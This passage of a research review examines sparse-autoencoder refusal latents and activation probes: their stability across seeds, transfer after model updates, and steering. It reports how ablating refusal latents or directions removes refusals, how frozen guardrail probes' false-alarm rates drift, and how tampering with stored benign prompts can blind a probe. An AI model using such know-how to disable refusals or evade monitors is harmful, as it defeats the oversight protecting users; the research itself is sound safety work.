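Researchers can correct the ranking without retraining by excluding latents whose decoder vectors have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. Of the 50 most important latents that remained, 78% to 96% had a match in another run. This check would be worthwhile for refusal latents chosen by their causal effect, as Yeo and colleagues chose them, at least in models where one direction dominates. In Llama 3.1 8B, an intermediate case, 56% of the top 50 were shared before any correction.

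Gemma 2 is an exception, with 87% of the top 50 latents shared in the 2B version and 92% in the 9B version, without any correction. That is encouraging for the many refusal studies that use Gemma 2, but Delisle and Tan ranked latents by their effect on predictions of ordinary text. Ranking them by their effect on refusal could select different latents.

### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Studies of Gemma 2 often take their latents from Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed. They say this probably affected an earlier study that found latents from neighbouring layers matched well.

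SAEs that share an initialisation can end up with similar dictionaries because training may not move their latents far. Suppose two SAEs start from the same decoder vector, and training changes it in unrelated directions until each version has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. The two trained vectors then have a cosine of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with each other, already close to the usual threshold. With independent starts and equally unrelated changes, it would be near zero. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionaries from examples in the training data. It cites concurrent work by the same authors that attributes the reported stability of these SAEs to shared initialisation.

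If two teams find the same refusal latent in the same Gemma Scope SAE, they have replicated the analysis of one dictionary, but they have not provided independent evidence that the latent is stable across seeds. Finding a similar latent at a neighbouring layer is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 allow a proper check only for some latents in Gemma 3 models.

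### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers often argue that an SAE has found real features because its latents are easy to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested this argument by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. They used three baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B:

- a frozen decoder, whose vectors stay at their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, which fixes what each latent responds to, apart from its activation threshold
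- a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 to their starting values

The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts the model states (0.73 against 0.72). Some baseline latents had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

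Most of the close results came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random because its vectors can turn by up to 37 degrees and its encoder trains normally. SAEs with a fully frozen decoder or encoder did clearly worse on some tests. For example, explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs was 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version and 0.85 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

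Still, the results seriously weaken the argument from interpretability. A clear explanation shows that a latent's activity follows a recognisable pattern in text. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain many that follow such patterns, even if its decoder vectors stay close to random directions. The label "harmful requests" is therefore poor evidence that a latent matches a unit the model uses.

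Checking stability across seeds can reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many of the latents still got high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared across seeds. But stability alone is not enough. Every run uses the same data, so an accidental cue in it can produce the same latent each time. A stable latent may also have no effect on the model's behaviour.

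### Remedies and what they cost

When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on latent values to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match across seeds rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Another of their methods removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% and also improved the reconstruction of everything else. But only 44% to 68% of latents across the whole dictionary were shared, so these methods mainly stabilize the most important latents.

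Penalising the SAE's weights has a larger drawback. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested this on Pythia 70M. By a strict definition like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of working latents found in other runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with a latent produced the expected change in 13% of samples, up from 6%. But about 90% of the latents stopped working, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

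Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several runs:

1. Train SAEs from different seeds and collect all their decoder vectors.
2. Drop any vector that has a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool.
3. Estimate how often each remaining latent reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often, and train it briefly.

The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and it predicted concepts from single latents slightly more accurately. It scored slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs instead of one, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable latents. The brief final training also made some latents less stable again.

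Pooling could have another drawback for safety research, because it favours latents that reappear often, and latents for rare concepts tend to reappear less. A pooled dictionary might therefore lose a latent for an unusual kind of harm that only some runs found. Keeping every distinct latent would avoid this but make the dictionary much larger.

### What to expect for refusal and harm latents

Latents for refusals and dangerous requests may be less stable across seeds, because rare latents are less stable and such content is probably rare in the ordinary web text on which many SAEs are trained. But a latent that responds to many different harmful requests would be more like the broad, meaning-based latents that usually reappear than the ones tied to word fragments. A latent for a trigger word such as "bomb" might behave more like the word-fragment latents, in which case seed stability could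 differ between harm and request style.

Joad and colleagues averaged ten latents for each kind of refusal. If those ten behave like a random sample of latents, then at the average reappearance rate of 0.75 from GPT-2, seven or eight would have a match in a new run, and the chance of all ten having one would be about $0.75^{10} \approx 6\%$. At Paulo and Belrose's rate of 30%, only about three would have a match. Even then, the averaged direction might persist if the new latents covered the same space.

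A direct test would be to retrain SAEs on one chat model from several seeds and select refusal latents in each with the same prompts. Researchers could then compare the selected latents by decoder vector and by activity on prompts that vary harm, refusal and style separately. Ablating each latent and its match from another seed would show whether they have the same effect on refusals. Researchers should also compare the space spanned by each SAE's selected latents, because different latents might span the same space.

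## Probes and latents carried over to new data and updated models

Comparisons between seeds keep the training text and the language model the same, but in practice both change. Researchers train SAEs on general text and then apply them to chat requests, and companies update models they already monitor with probes. A latent that reappears with every seed could still be missing from an SAE trained on other text, and a working probe could fail after the model is updated.

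### Training text and the refusal direction

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so it is less likely to have one for something that rarely occurs in its training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what this means for refusal. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. For one they used the Pile, a large collection of general text, and for the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

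Kissane and colleagues passed harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE and computed the difference between the mean reconstructions for the two sets. The chat-trained SAE's result was much closer than the Pile SAE's to the refusal direction in the original activations. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated that direction about as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Ablating the chat-trained SAE's latent closest to the refusal direction bypassed refusals slightly more often than ablating the direction itself.

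The closest latent in the Pile SAE was active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the closest in the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. The training text may therefore affect whether a search for refusal latents finds something closer to trigger words or to refusal. This difference would have been hard to predict from the usual quality measure, since the two SAEs explained 81% and 75% of the variance on chat text.

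Kissane and colleagues also found that a base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the version of the model.

These were interim results from one small model with one SAE per dataset, and some of the difference between individual latents could come from the random seed. Chat data only partly fixed the problem in a later test by Smith and colleagues on a larger model, where SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe.

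### Base-model latents in chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, asked whether chat training creates new features or changes when existing ones are active. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, then applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from general to chat data, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed too. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The losses were smallest for Qwen, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in its base training data.

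Galichin and colleagues tested whether base SAEs transfer only because the base and chat models' activations are nearly identical. They ran the same text through both models and kept the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was still closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. But only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes when they are active.

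For refusal, they ranked the latents of one Gemma 2 2B SAE by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both lists. They then combined the decoder vectors from each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and used the two resulting directions to intervene on the chat model:

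| | 64 latents picked in the chat model | 64 latents picked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation (100% before) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Latents from a base-model SAE can therefore control refusal in a chat model. It's less clear whether chat training added anything new. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for only $0.51^2 \approx 26\%$ of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include something the base SAE lacks. The direction built from the chat list also came closer to its target, which may be why it worked better. The chat activations came from the template's last token and the base activations from a line break, so the choice of token may explain some of the difference between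 the lists.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post from Kissane's group, reports that base models refuse some harmful requests, though less often than chat models. This contradicts Galichin and colleagues, who treat such refusal as absent in base models. Chat training strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, but it seemed to give LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, additional or different representations of refusal. Whether an SAE trained on a base model contains the relevant refusal latents may therefore depend on how much chatbot text the model was trained on.

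Good reconstruction does not guarantee that individual latents remain useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tracked models repeatedly retrained on their own output. The original SAEs reconstructed each successive generation's activations less accurately, and fine-tuning the SAEs restored most of the lost accuracy. On Pythia models, however, probes on the top few latents still performed worse after this fine-tuning, while probes on all latents did not. The information was still present but no longer concentrated in the same few latents.

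The size of the loss also depends on the kind of update. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied released SAEs to copies of Gemma 3 1B with half the weights removed. Unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with the pruning method Wanda, and to 7.7% when the smallest weights were removed. Removing the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

### Ranking, threshold and direction

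A frozen probe can survive an update in one respect and fail in another:

- The ranking is stable if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones as often as before. AUROC measures this.
- The threshold is stable if the old cutoff still produces the same rate of false alarms.
- The direction is stable if the difference between the harmful and harmless averages still points the same way.

As an invented example, let activations have two numbers and let the probe's score be the first. Harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(3, 0)$, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what three different updates would do:

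| Update | Direction turns by | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Every prompt gains 0.27 on the first number | 0° | 0.98 | 2% | 83% |
| Harmful prompts gain 2 on the second number | 34° | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Harmful average falls from 3 to 1.5 on the first number | 0° | 0.86 | 1% | 20% |

Adding 0.27 to every score doubles the false alarms because more harmless prompts now pass the threshold of 2.33. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. The probe even seems to have improved, because it catches more harmful prompts.

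### The direction turns and the ranking holds

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

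Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which share alarming words, and tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data. AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

Meanwhile, distillation had rotated the difference between the unsafe and safe averages by 17° to 35°. This rotation does not seem specific to safety. Tsatsos computed 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

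If the two classes had only rotated away from the probe by an angle $\theta$, the probe would have kept $\cos\theta$ of their separation, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn may therefore be like the 34° turn in the invented example, which changed only a number that the probe ignores for the harmful prompts. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it comes from only four model families.

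A ranking that carries over is useful only if it is accurate. On XSTest, the probes did much better than the best text-only classifier (AUROC 0.73). On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the base models' probes scored 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, these probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They evidently respond in part to how a request sounds, even though their training data contained alarming words in both classes.

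Those false alarms occurred on the base models, before any update. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, although AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042.

### False alarms at a frozen threshold

Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold, which nobody had set for a particular false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, instead set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then measured what happened to that rate. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets, which gives 18 comparisons. The table shows six of them:

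| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful caught, before | Harmful caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
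| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts. Across all 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. That drop is arguably worse than the increases, because the probe also went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to 37%.

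The updates that start from base models look more damaging, but the prompt format could explain some of the difference. In the first phase of the study, Shire and Kim gave the chat models raw text without the chat template, and the false-alarm rate doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, they used the template with chat models, and the rate doubled in only two of nine. The choice of token may matter too. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase at the template's last token, no false-alarm rate doubled, and two that had not fallen by half before now did. They also reselected the layer for that repeat, so the token may not explain all of the change.

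Shire and Kim also tried a nonlinear probe, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network in the nine first-phase comparisons. False alarms still at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe, and AUROC again barely changed.

Most of the drift came from changes in the average and spread of the benign scores. Shire and Kim checked this by taking each old score $f$ and computing

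$$\tilde{f} = \mu_1 + (f - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the average and standard deviation before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. Counting how many adjusted scores passed the threshold gave the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Adjusting only the average did so in 73%.

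Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. The false-alarm rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after training on Alpaca's everyday instructions, and by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 after training on a safety dataset. The small effect of Alpaca is consistent with the results from the 138 benign fine-tunes, in which the harm readout at the request's last token still worked. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the probe's harmful side, but they ran each kind of training only once.

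### Repairing the threshold and repairing the ranking

The simplest repair is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold at the top 1% of their probe scores. This needs no new labels, and in the nine first-phase comparisons it brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. At the new threshold, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts on the updated Mistral model, compared with 40% before the update, so the apparent gain in detection was not real.

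The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores raises the threshold above every benign prompt's score, and the probe then catches less than 2% of harmful prompts.

A new threshold can't help a probe that has become worse at ranking prompts. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a frozen probe's accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% after models were fine-tuned on a few examples. Resetting the threshold raised the lowest accuracy only to about 60%. The false alarm rate on new benign prompts was 4% to 9%, against a target of 5%.

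*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that rankings deteriorated more often. Its experiments covered two chat models, six layers and four kinds of linear probe. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA fine-tuning. Shire and Kim saw much smaller losses from their own fine-tuning and could not say whether the model, the data or the amount of training explains the difference.

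Duan's harmfulness probes had such drops in 36% of cases and the "refusal-compliance" probes in 8%. Both kinds of probe detect harmfulness, on different datasets, because the labels for the refusal-compliance probes came from XSTest's division into safe and unsafe prompts, with no record of whether the model refused. The difference is therefore not evidence that refusal is the more stable signal.

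The harmfulness information usually survived the update, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model.
2. Fit a map that turns the new activations into the old ones.
3. Apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations.

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC back above 0.70. It does not reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two such maps in 27 comparisons, and the false-alarm rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with one map and in 13 with the other.

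A probe can also avoid depending on a fixed direction in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each activation $x$ by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\angle(x, a_1),\, \dots,\, \angle(x, a_k)\big)$$

After an update, the anchors go through the new model too. If the update only rotates the activations, the angles between them stay the same, and so does the probe's score. These probes lost less AUROC after updates than ordinary probes did. They could also be used on unrelated models, although AUROC on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, fell from 0.95 on the original model to 0.86 on others. Llama Guard 3 labelled the BeaverTails examples based on the request and reply together. A harmful request that the model refused would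 normally count as safe, so these probes detect unsafe replies and cannot separate harmfulness from refusal.

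## Ablating and amplifying refusal latents

Researchers ablate or amplify a refusal latent to test whether it influences the model's replies. It may have no influence even if it reappears in a retrained SAE or keeps working after a model update.

### Handles and bottlenecks

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) take the pragmatic view that a latent mediates refusal if intervening on it reliably changes the model's behaviour. Under this definition, the latent may still respond to several unrelated things, and other latents may also be able to control refusal.

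*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes two things that "mediates" can mean. A set of latents is a causal handle on a behaviour if changing the latents changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if no other allowed change to the activations can restore the suppressed behaviour while the latents are held fixed. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever $a + b \ge 1$, and a harmful request gives the latents the values $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$. Setting $a$ to zero stops the refusal, so $a$ is a handle. But raising $b$ to 1 brings the refusal back while $a$ stays at zero, so $a$ is not a bottleneck. The paper reports that suppressed behaviour can also return in language models while the chosen latents stay fixed.

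An intervention can also change behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that common interventions push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. This is harmless if the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it triggers another pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance between the changed activation and ordinary ones can't distinguish these cases, because it grows in both.

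### One amplified latent in Phi-3 Mini

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues tried amplifying a refusal latent as a safety measure for Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They looked for candidates in a single reply, in which the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents were active on two or more tokens of that reply. After testing candidates on 250 prompts, they chose the latent that most consistently raised refusals of unsafe prompts. They held its value at 10 or 12 on every token, whatever the text.

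The table compares this with a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the multi-turn attacks are attempts to draw out harmful content over several messages.

| Measure | No change | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
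| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering the latent clearly affects refusal, but at the higher setting it also lowered MMLU accuracy most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The system prompt stopped more of the multi-turn attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, although it led to more refusals of safe XSTest prompts.

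O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far too often. Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy did similar or greater damage, and led Phi-3 to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from holding any latent at a high value rather than from a special link between refusal and reasoning, though one comparison latent is weak evidence.

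Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. The paper also gives a refusal rate of 60.65% on safe XSTest prompts, but this is probably a copying error, because the figure is identical to the GSM8K score before rounding and doesn't match any whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a rough account of how one latent can disturb so much else. Adding $\alpha\, d_f$ to an activation changes a later latent $j$ by about

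$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,(g_j \cdot d_f)$$

where $d_f$ is the decoder vector of the amplified latent and $g_j$ describes how latent $j$ responds to small changes in the activation. If $g_j \cdot d_f$ is 0.02, a push of strength 1 moves latent $j$ by only 0.02, but a push of strength 12 moves it by 0.24, and thousands of latents may have overlaps of that size. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and could partly predict the side effects beforehand, for instance from how crowded the decoder vectors around a latent are. The best predictor differed between models, and the predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B. These were latents in general, so refusal latents could be better or worse than average.

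### High refusal rates and a random latent that removed refusals

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 and steered two of the models with one refusal latent each. For Qwen3-4B, they report refusal rates of 0.95 on unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.93 on a mixture of other harmful instructions. Those numbers need the rest of the table beside them:

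| Prompts | No steering | Refusal latent | Random latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 68.5% | 95.0% | 2.3% |
| XSTest, safe | 3.2% | 51.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed harmful instructions | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.2% |
| Alpaca, safe | 0.8% | 28.5% | 4.3% |

The refusal latent raised refusals of safe prompts more than refusals of unsafe ones, because the model already refused most of the unsafe prompts. Refusals of safe prompts also rose more on WildGuard, from 4.4% to 30.7%, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 40.5% to 54.9%. He et al. wanted the steered model to refuse every request, harmful or not, so over-refusal is not a failure by their standard, but it does mean that the latent promotes refusal in general and doesn't make the model better at recognising harm.

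The most puzzling part of the result is that the random latent, used as a control, eliminated nearly all refusals of unsafe prompts. A control should leave behaviour roughly unchanged. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the choice of latent matters, which is fair, since the two latents had opposite effects. But it also suggests that an intervention of this size can break refusal whatever the latent represents. The refusal latent also broke refusal at higher strengths, where refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near zero after rising at first.

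The scoring makes the collapse hard to interpret. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Garbled text contains no such phrase, so the random latent may have made the model either comply or write nonsense. Phrase matching would also count a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal. He and colleagues chose the steering strength from results on the same three datasets, so 0.95 and 0.93 are closer to best cases than to what a new set of prompts would give. Testing many random latents, along with random vectors like those Joad and colleagues used as a second control, would show how much of the effect steering in an arbitrary direction can cause.

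### Suppressing harmful replies and amplifying refusals together

Amplifying a refusal latent does not remove whatever leads the model towards a harmful answer, so Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, combined amplification with ablation in Qwen3.5-4B-Base. For each harmful prompt, they let the model begin its reply, then set to zero the latents that most supported that beginning. They also amplified latents that were more active in refusals than in either neutral or harmful answers.

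Their test set, GUISE, has 900 harmful requests with plausible cover stories, such as a film producer who wants to pass off suspicious money as small crowdfunding donations. Ding and colleagues revised the requests until this model answered most of them, so the high starting rate of harmful replies is by design. MMLU-Pro and GPQA measure general ability with difficult questions.

| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe reply | Garbled | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
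|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Random latents set to zero | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% |

The random control for REINS changed almost nothing, unlike the one for Qwen3. However, it zeroed latents instead of adding their decoder vectors. Adding a decoder vector always changes the activation, whereas zeroing a latent has no effect if it is already inactive, as most latents are on any given token. The REINS control shows that zeroing arbitrary latents doesn't help, but it is weak evidence about the effect of steering in a random direction as strongly as in the refusal direction.

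Using only the suppression half of REINS reduced harmful replies but often produced safe replies that were not refusals. Amplification alone produced more refusals, but many replies were still harmful. The comparison with older methods is less informative because the Refusal-SAE baseline, for which the paper cites O'Brien and colleagues, suppresses latents instead of amplifying them. Its poor result therefore does not test their method.

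The gate applies the steering only when a prompt's latents resemble those of known harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested this kind of conditional steering. The gate removed nearly all of the loss in general ability, but it makes safety depend on a harm detector, with the usual confounds. In the crowdfunding example, the harmful prompt is a story several sentences long and its harmless counterpart is one short question about how to build support "legitimately", so a gate could tell them apart by wording rather than harmfulness.

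Qwen3.5-4B-Base refused less than 4% of the GUISE prompts before steering, and Ding and colleagues found its refusal latents by running it on refusals they had written. The experiment is good evidence that these latents can produce refusals, but it can't show that the model normally uses them to refuse, because it rarely refused these prompts without steering.

### Harm latents that feed refusal latents

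Yeo and colleagues studied chat models that do refuse, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs trained on the base versions. They began with latents whose decoder vectors lay close to the refusal direction and ranked these by attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a latent took another value:

$$\text{effect}_j \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\,(f'_j - f_j)$$

Here $m$ measures how likely the model is to open with a refusal, $f_j$ is the latent's normal value, and $f'_j$ is its value in a run where the model doesn't refuse. If $m$ rises by 0.02 for each unit of the latent and the latent falls from 5 to 0, the estimated change in $m$ is −0.1. The estimate avoids a separate experiment for each latent, but it assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the latent and covers only the first word of the reply. Yeo and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several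 intermediate values and then tested the selected latents on complete replies.

Without the restriction to latents near the refusal direction, attribution on Gemma often picked latents for creativity or programming syntax, among other things. Selecting latents by closeness to the direction alone worked on Llama but not on Gemma. Yeo and colleagues selected the latents on the same prompts they used for evaluation, so the results show that small sets of latents can control refusal on those prompts, but they don't show how well one fixed set would work on other prompts.

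Their division into refusal latents, common to seven categories of harm, and harm latents, specific to some of them, gave seven refusal latents in Gemma and ten in Llama. Intervening on the refusal latents changed refusal more than intervening on the harm latents did, even for the category that the harm latents came from. The table shows how strongly suppressing the harm latents affected the refusal latents and the first word of the reply:

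| Effect of suppression | Gemma, harm latents | Gemma, random latents | Llama, harm latents | Llama, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-latent activity | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of opening with "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The random sets were 100 times larger, so this is a demanding control. The harm latents evidently influence the refusal latents. However, about half of the refusal latents' activity remained, so they must have other inputs, or some harm latents were missed. Yeo and colleagues also pushed the harm latents to negative values, which an SAE encoder never produces. Setting them to zero might have a smaller effect.

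These harm latents differ from the ones Ding and colleagues suppressed, although their descriptions are similar. Yeo and colleagues chose latents for their effect on refusal, so suppressing them made refusal less likely. Ding and colleagues chose latents that supported the harmful answer, so suppressing them made harmful answers less likely. A latent labelled "harm" could belong to either group or both, so the label alone doesn't predict how suppressing it will change behaviour.

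Yeo and colleagues also trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests and tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The correct label for these disguised requests in the test was "harmless", because the model had not refused them. A probe on the refusal latents scored 85% for Gemma and 66% for Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for a linear probe on raw activations. The linear probe for Llama had therefore flagged 97% of these harmful requests as harmful. The result supports the claim that the refusal latents track refusal. It does not show that a probe on them detects harm better, although Yeo and colleagues present it as better classification of adversarial prompts.

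### Comparing latents with a direction on equal terms

Researchers often hope that editing a few latents will change a behaviour with fewer side effects than editing a direction, which may mix several concepts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by weakening refusal both ways and checking the side effects of each. Their refusal direction was the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average for harmful prompts that it answered. This contrast holds harm roughly fixed, although the refused prompts may still have been more bluntly worded. They ranked SAE latents by how closely the latents' decoder vectors matched this direction, so both methods had the same target.

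A comparison at arbitrary strengths would be unfair, since a weak intervention always looks gentle. Luo and colleagues therefore matched the methods in two ways. They compared settings that produced the same amount of harmful compliance, and settings that changed the activations by the same relative amount:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

A reply counted as harmful compliance only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check.

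On Gemma 2 9B, the methods had about the same overall effect. At matched size of change, ablating latents produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful compliance than the direction did. This may not mean that ablating latents is more efficient, because the direction was applied at every layer, as is usual, and the latents were ablated at only one. If a total change of 0.30 is spread evenly over the model's 42 layers, each layer changes by about 0.007, while the ablation made its whole change in one layer.

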